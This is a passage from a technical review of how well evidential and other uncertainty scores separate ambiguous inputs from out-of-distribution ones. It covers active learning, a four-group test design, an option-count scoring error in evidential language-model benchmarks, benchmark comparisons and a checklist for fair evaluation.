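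If the two cases are equally common, matching the action to the case costs 2.6 per input on average. Sending everything to a person costs 3, and always taking a second photograph costs 4.8. Matching saves only 0.4 over sending everything to a person because a review costs just 3. If a review costs 6, matching costs 4.1 and saves 1.9. If a review costs less than 2.2, a person should see both cases, so there is no reason to separate them.

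Mistakenly sending an ambiguous photograph to a person wastes 0.8, while mistakenly taking a second photograph of an unfamiliar object wastes 4.4. The system should therefore ask a person whenever the chance that the input is unfamiliar exceeds 0.8 / (0.8 + 4.4), or about 15%. This is a reason to set a low ignorance threshold, although the exact value depends on how well the score separates the two cases on test data.

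### Choosing which inputs to label

In active learning, people label only some of the inputs, and the system can choose the ones whose labels would improve it most. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* selects inputs by both vacuity and dissonance. A NeurIPS (2020) review of the paper describes the selection score as a weighted sum in which the weight on vacuity changes over time. Hoarau (2023) proposes a similar strategy based on discord (how far the evidence contradicts itself) and nonspecificity.

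In 2017, Sharma and Bilgic compared inputs with conflicting evidence to inputs with insufficient evidence. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each feature, and started with ten labelled examples. At each step they took the ten inputs the classifier was least sure of. One strategy then chose the input with the strongest evidence for both classes, and another chose the one with the weakest.

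Labelling inputs with conflicting evidence gave a higher AUROC than ordinary uncertainty sampling, which labels the least certain input, on seven of eight datasets. Labelling inputs with insufficient evidence did worse on seven of the eight. On California housing data, the classifier needed 59 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80 with conflicting evidence and 199 with uncertainty sampling. With insufficient evidence, it had not reached 0.80 after 500 labels. In a separate test, five people labelled 200 film reviews, and their speed and accuracy differed little between reviews with conflicting evidence and those with insufficient evidence.

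This seems to contradict the advice that more data does not resolve ambiguity. Sharma and Bilgic argue that the conflict often came from the classifier's poor estimates. Compared with inputs that had insufficient evidence, inputs with conflicting evidence had less support in the labelled data, and the classifier's predictions for them varied more. With so few labels, an apparent conflict may disappear once a person labels the input. A conflict that remains after thousands of similar examples is more likely to be real ambiguity.

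Their "insufficient evidence" also differs from distance from the training data, as ignorance did in the heart data, because familiar inputs can have features that barely favour either class. The result therefore gives no reason to avoid labelling distant inputs. Someone looking for examples of new classes should select inputs by distance, not by weak evidence.

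## Testing whether the two cases are really separated

The rules for acting on a flagged input work only if conflict is high for ambiguous inputs and ignorance is high for unfamiliar ones. Most tests so far only use AUROC to measure how well a single score separates familiar inputs from OOD inputs.

### What the usual test leaves out

A score that rises for every hard input can do well on this test. Suppose the familiar test set has 950 clear photographs and 50 ambiguous ones, and a score gives low values to the clear photographs and equally high values to the ambiguous and OOD ones. An OOD photograph then outranks every clear photograph and, on average, half of the ambiguous ones, so the AUROC is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. A score that ranked every ambiguous photograph above every OOD one would still have an AUROC of 0.95. On a test that compared only ambiguous photographs with OOD ones,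 the first score would have an AUROC of 0.5, the second would have 0, and a perfect ignorance score would have 1.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, call the general problem the "Total Uncertainty Trap". Researchers usually check that an ambiguity estimate rises with ambiguity and that an ignorance estimate rises with ignorance. The sum of the two estimates rises with both, so one undivided score passes both checks. de Jong and colleagues therefore add a requirement that each estimate should stay still when only the other quantity changes.

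Another weakness of the OOD test is that a detector can do well on it without measuring ignorance. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best score a detector can give an input for this test is how common the input is in the OOD data divided by how common it is in the familiar data. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the network. If the OOD images are house numbers, for example, a detector built to recognise house numbers will have an AUROC near 1.

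Paplhám and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as regret, the extra error a classifier makes because it does not have the true class probabilities. They ranked fourteen methods by how well each found familiar images with high regret, and again by how well each detected OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for near OOD images and 0.04 for far ones. Vacuity is closer in purpose to an unfamiliarity score than to regret, so a good OOD result supports using it to flag unfamiliar images such as lawnmowers, but not to estimate how wrong the network's probabilities are.

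### A test with four groups

Testing the claim itself takes four groups of inputs, which should produce different pairs of scores:

| Group | Example | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, known | A typical cat | Low | Low |
| Ambiguous, known | An animal with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle | High | Low |
| Near OOD | A wolf | Uncertain, since it may resemble two known animals | High |
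| Far OOD | A lawnmower | Low | Highest |

The most important comparison is between ambiguous and OOD inputs. Ignorance should be higher for the OOD inputs and conflict higher for the ambiguous ones. Near and far OOD inputs need separate comparisons, because an ignorance score can detect far inputs such as lawnmowers but miss near ones such as wolves.

The test should also compare ambiguous inputs with clear ones. In this comparison, conflict should have an AUROC near 1 and ignorance an AUROC near 0.5. A value somewhat above 0.5 is acceptable for ignorance because ambiguous inputs are often rarer in the training data, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found for ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*.

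The direct comparison should also include plain entropy, which can do well there without separating conflict from ignorance. With ten classes, an even split between two of them has an entropy of 1 bit, while an even spread over all ten has 3.32 bits. A network that spreads its probability widely on OOD inputs will therefore give them higher entropy than a photograph that could be a cat or a dog. Entropy loses this advantage when the network sees a wolf and splits its probability evenly between dog and fox, because that also gives 1 bit. Separate scores for conflict and ignorance are worth having only if they beat entropy in this comparison.

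Yoon and Kim come closest to running this test. They trained networks on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clean handwritten digits with ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. In their histograms, the standard evidential network's ignorance scores for ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with those for clothing, and some clean digits also scored high. The penalty on evidence for the wrong classes would explain this. Their own flexible variant of evidential deep learning, which replaces the Dirichlet distribution, separated clean digits, ambiguous digits and clothing.

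They also ran the usual test of separating all the digits from the clothing, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. An ordinary softmax network scored 98.1, the standard evidential network 92.2 and the flexible variant 99.8. The softmax network beat the standard evidential network on data where the theory should help most. The experiment had no near OOD group.

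### Where the test inputs come from

Ambiguous inputs are easiest to find in datasets where many people labelled the same item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, from 2,571 online workers. The images they disagreed on most can form the ambiguous group, and those nearly all agreed on can form the clear group. For text, Sulc's sentence pairs come from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged each pair. ImageNet-ReaL has labels from several annotators for ImageNet's validation images. The DCIC collection covers eight real-world tasks, including plankton, tree species and microscope images of mouse bone.

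Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of ambiguity. Workers who are not biologists may disagree about a plankton species that an expert could identify from the same image. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) set this problem aside in *probly*, a software package and benchmark, and treat the labelling process as part of how the data arise. An ambiguous input should also resemble images the network saw in training. CIFAR-10H covers only test images, so it does not show how many similar images the training set contains. DCIC also has several labels for its training images, so researchers can check this there.

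OpenOOD is the standard image benchmark for the OOD groups, with fixed sets of near and far OOD images. CIFAR-100 commonly serves as the near set for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues use two near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from the classes most easily confused with ImageNet's. NINCO has 5,879 images that its makers inspected one by one, because older OOD sets contained objects from ImageNet's classes. A score that correctly treats such an object as familiar is marked wrong. The far sets in Hofman and colleagues' tests are iNaturalist, which has photographs of species, and a collection of textures.

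Removing overlapping classes can go too far and make a near out-of-distribution test easier. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) kept only 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, such as flowers and household items. This left out related animals, such as foxes, which a network trained on cats and dogs is most likely to mistake for one of its training classes.

Blurred or noisy versions of familiar images fit neither group well. A badly blurred photo of a cat is OOD because its source has changed, but it may also look like a dog. Mucsányi and colleagues used corrupted ImageNet photographs as their OOD data, so their results concern changes in image quality more than new classes. A four-group test should report corrupted images separately.

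### When extra answer options inflate the score

A scoring mistake can also make OOD detection look good. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found one while trying to reproduce published results for evidential language models. These models read a multiple-choice question and output evidence for each answer letter. Their vacuity is K/S, where K is the number of answer options.

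The original researchers had fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model, on OpenBookQA, whose questions have four options. For OOD data, they used CSQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options, and the challenge and easy parts of ARC, a set of science questions (ARC-C and ARC-E). They reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.95 for vacuity with their own variant of evidential deep learning. McNamara came close to these figures with the researchers' released code but not with an independent implementation. The released code scored the ARC questions as if they had five options, although 7,750 of the 7,787 have four. This setting came from an earlier project's code, and at least one later project has copied it.

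Suppose the familiar and OOD questions both have vacuities between 0.10 and 0.12, and vacuity separates them no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Changing K from 4 to 5 for the OOD questions alone, while S and the model's answers and evidence stay the same, multiplies their vacuities by 1.25. They now lie between 0.125 and 0.15, above those of every familiar question, so the AUROC is 1.

McNamara proves that adding options does no harm if every question gets them. Adding m options with no evidence changes a vacuity u to

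(K + m) / (S + m) = u(K + m) / (K + mu).

The new value always rises with u, and the formula is the same for familiar and OOD questions, so the order of the questions and the AUROC stay the same. With K = 4 and m = 1, for example, 0.2 becomes 0.238 and 0.5 becomes 0.556. On ARC-C, the AUROC was 0.581 when both sets had the same number of options, from four to eight. When only the OOD questions gained options, it rose to 0.851 with one extra option and to 0.926 with four.

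The table gives the AUROC of vacuity in McNamara's own implementation, for standard evidential deep learning and for the original researchers' variant. The familiar questions and the MMLU Math questions all have four options, so the five-option column for MMLU Math shows only the effect of the mistake.

| OOD questions | Standard, five options | Standard, four options | Variant, five options | Variant, four options |
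|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 0.840 | 0.494 | 0.972 | 0.545 |
| ARC-C | 0.859 | 0.581 | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| CSQA | 0.845 | 0.593 | 0.962 | 0.687 |
| MMLU Math | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.939 | 0.723 |

With matched counts, standard vacuity does no better than guessing on ARC-E. This isn't strong evidence against vacuity, because ARC-E and OpenBookQA are both multiple-choice science questions, and we shouldn't expect a model that can answer one to flag the other. Vacuity still reaches 0.898 on mathematics, which is a larger change of subject, but the model's highest answer probability does almost as well (0.891). For the variant, the highest probability (0.870) does much better than vacuity (0.723).

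The mistake also hid the difference between near and far OOD data. With five options, the variant appeared to detect ARC-E better than mathematics. McNamara repeated the experiment with a second language model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the standard method's AUROC on ARC-E fell from 0.863 to 0.376. A value below 0.5 means the familiar questions tended to have higher vacuity than the ARC-E questions.

McNamara recommends using the same K for both sets and treating any comparison with different values of K as uninterpretable. Dividing a score by its maximum for K classes does not solve the problem. In the released code, the fifth option received real evidence from the letter E, and even entropy scaled this way had an AUROC up to 0.311 too high. Matching K is also awkward when the questions actually have different numbers of options. For CSQA, McNamara dropped every question whose correct answer was E,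 which changed the set of questions as well as K.

The matched figures are uncertain because they come from one training run per method and model, and the two implementations gave 0.865 and 0.723 for the variant on mathematics. The effect of the mismatch is much more certain, because McNamara scored the same predictions both ways. Image classifiers mostly avoid the problem, since a network trained on CIFAR-10 has ten outputs for every image.

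### Do two scores measure two things?

A system can report separate numbers for ambiguity and ignorance that carry the same information. Mucsányi and colleagues tested for this in twelve methods, including evidential deep learning, that output a distribution over class probabilities. They used a common way to split each distribution's uncertainty, where the average entropy of the possible class probabilities represents ambiguity and the rest of the total entropy, called mutual information, represents ignorance.

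The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. Sorting images by either part would therefore flag nearly the same ones.

Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that the data themselves account for a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, and the uncertainty of an ordinary network. Nearly all the other methods had correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement, but the distance was unrelated to it. The distance was also the best detector of corrupted images, but its designers' method tunes it on such images, and its lead vanished when the corruption was one level more severe than in tuning.

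This favours taking the two scores from different sources, with distance for unfamiliarity and class probabilities for ambiguity. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) does this to find inputs that a network is likely to misclassify. Its ambiguity score depends on how probable the other classes are, given the input's features. Its atypicality score is high when few training examples of the predicted class have similar features. Finding misclassified inputs only requires at least one score to be high, so this task does not test whether the two scores are separate.

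de Jong and colleagues object to treating correlation as a failure. If ambiguous images are also the ones a network knows least about, accurate scores for the two must be correlated. Paplhám and colleagues measured the true quantities, using human labels as the reference, and found a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H and up to 0.62 on the DCIC datasets. That is a good reason not to judge methods by correlation on CIFAR-10. But these measurements cover only familiar images, and they count a network's overconfidence on an ambiguous photograph as ignorance. They do not excuse a score that ranks ambiguous photographs level with lawnmowers.

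A better test changes one cause at a time. de Jong and colleagues retrained networks on 1% to 100% of the training data, since more data should lower ignorance without changing ambiguity. They also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should raise ambiguity with little effect on ignorance. None of the four methods they tried was evidential. With the entropy-based split, the ignorance estimate changed roughly as expected, especially for ensembles, but the ambiguity estimate also changed with the amount of data. An ensemble trained on ImageNet from scratch showed the same pattern.

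Yoon and Kim trained evidential networks on 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Vacuity, the network's measure of its ignorance, did not fall consistently in the standard network as the data grew, but it did in their variant. Shuffling labels would probably be a harder test for vacuity, because disagreeing labels trigger the same penalty that raised it for ambiguous digits.

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether having two estimates helps a system choose which inputs to decline when it has to limit both its total error and the part of that error that better knowledge would remove. On two DCIC datasets, of pigs and of trees, the two kinds of error differed enough for separate estimates to matter. But the typical method's best weighted sum of its two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate did, and both remained far from the ideal.

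The results in Manchingal's *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) are somewhat encouraging for belief functions. Across six kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including the random-set network, entropy followed the network's confidence closely, while nonspecificity hardly did. Nonspecificity therefore doesn't just duplicate confidence. But a random number would also be unrelated to confidence, so nonspecificity must also rise for unfamiliar inputs to be useful.

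### What simpler scores achieve

Hofman and colleagues compared more than twenty methods on the same tasks, with three training runs each. The table gives the average AUROCs for detecting OOD images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Evidential deep learning (vacuity) | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
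| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper on the same ensemble | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

Vacuity did worse than a plain network in every column. On ImageNet the gap of about 0.04 is reliable, since results varied by 0.005 or less between runs. On CIFAR-10 the evidential network's far OOD result had a standard deviation of 0.022, as large as the gap. These networks were trained without outliers, and training with outliers improved vacuity a great deal in the earlier experiments.

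The credal wrapper needs no further training. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten networks gives. It then finds the highest and lowest entropy that a probability distribution within those limits can have, and uses the difference as the ignorance score. The limits work much like belief and plausibility. Using this score raised the ensemble's AUROC by 0.008 to 0.024, so a range of probabilities is useful for representing ignorance here. Unlike vacuity, which came from a single network trained to output its own evidence, the range came from disagreement between separately trained networks.

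A single network with a distance score can also perform about as well as an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, Ray averaged results over house numbers, the filtered CIFAR-100 classes and random noise. The distance to the nearest training examples had an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.887 for ODIN, which adjusts an ordinary network's probabilities, and 0.883 for an ensemble of five networks. Hofman and colleagues' ensemble scored higher on different OOD images, so baselines should be run in the same experiment instead of taken from published scores.

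Energy scores are harder to classify because they depend on the network whose outputs they use. In Sulc's experiment, an energy score matched the ignorance from the same network. *GEM-FI* (2026) sensibly compares highest probability, total evidence, energy, entropy and mutual information as scores on a single evidential model, using both near and far OOD images. If energy or entropy does as well as total evidence on that model, any improvement comes from the training and not from the evidential score.

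### A checklist for a fair test

1. Score the familiar and OOD inputs with the same number of classes, and state that number.
2. Compare each new score with the highest probability, entropy and energy from the same trained network, and with a distance score and an ensemble. Include these baselines in the comparison of ambiguous with OOD inputs.
3. Train each network several times and report the spread. Five runs were too few to rank Sulc's single networks, so small gaps need more.
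4. Set every threshold without the OOD data used for testing. One way is to choose the ignorance threshold that flags 5% of familiar validation inputs, and to set the conflict threshold on validation inputs with several human labels. Ray's own method reached an average AUROC of 0.948, but its final stage learned from 5,000 house-number images, and the test then used other images from the same collection.
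5. Decide in advance whether a high or a low value of each score should mean "unfamiliar". One method in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark had an AUROC of 0.220 on far OOD images, which would become 0.780 if someone reversed the score after seeing the result.
6. Report conflict and ignorance separately for each of the four groups, and compute both before a combination rule moves any conflict to Θ.
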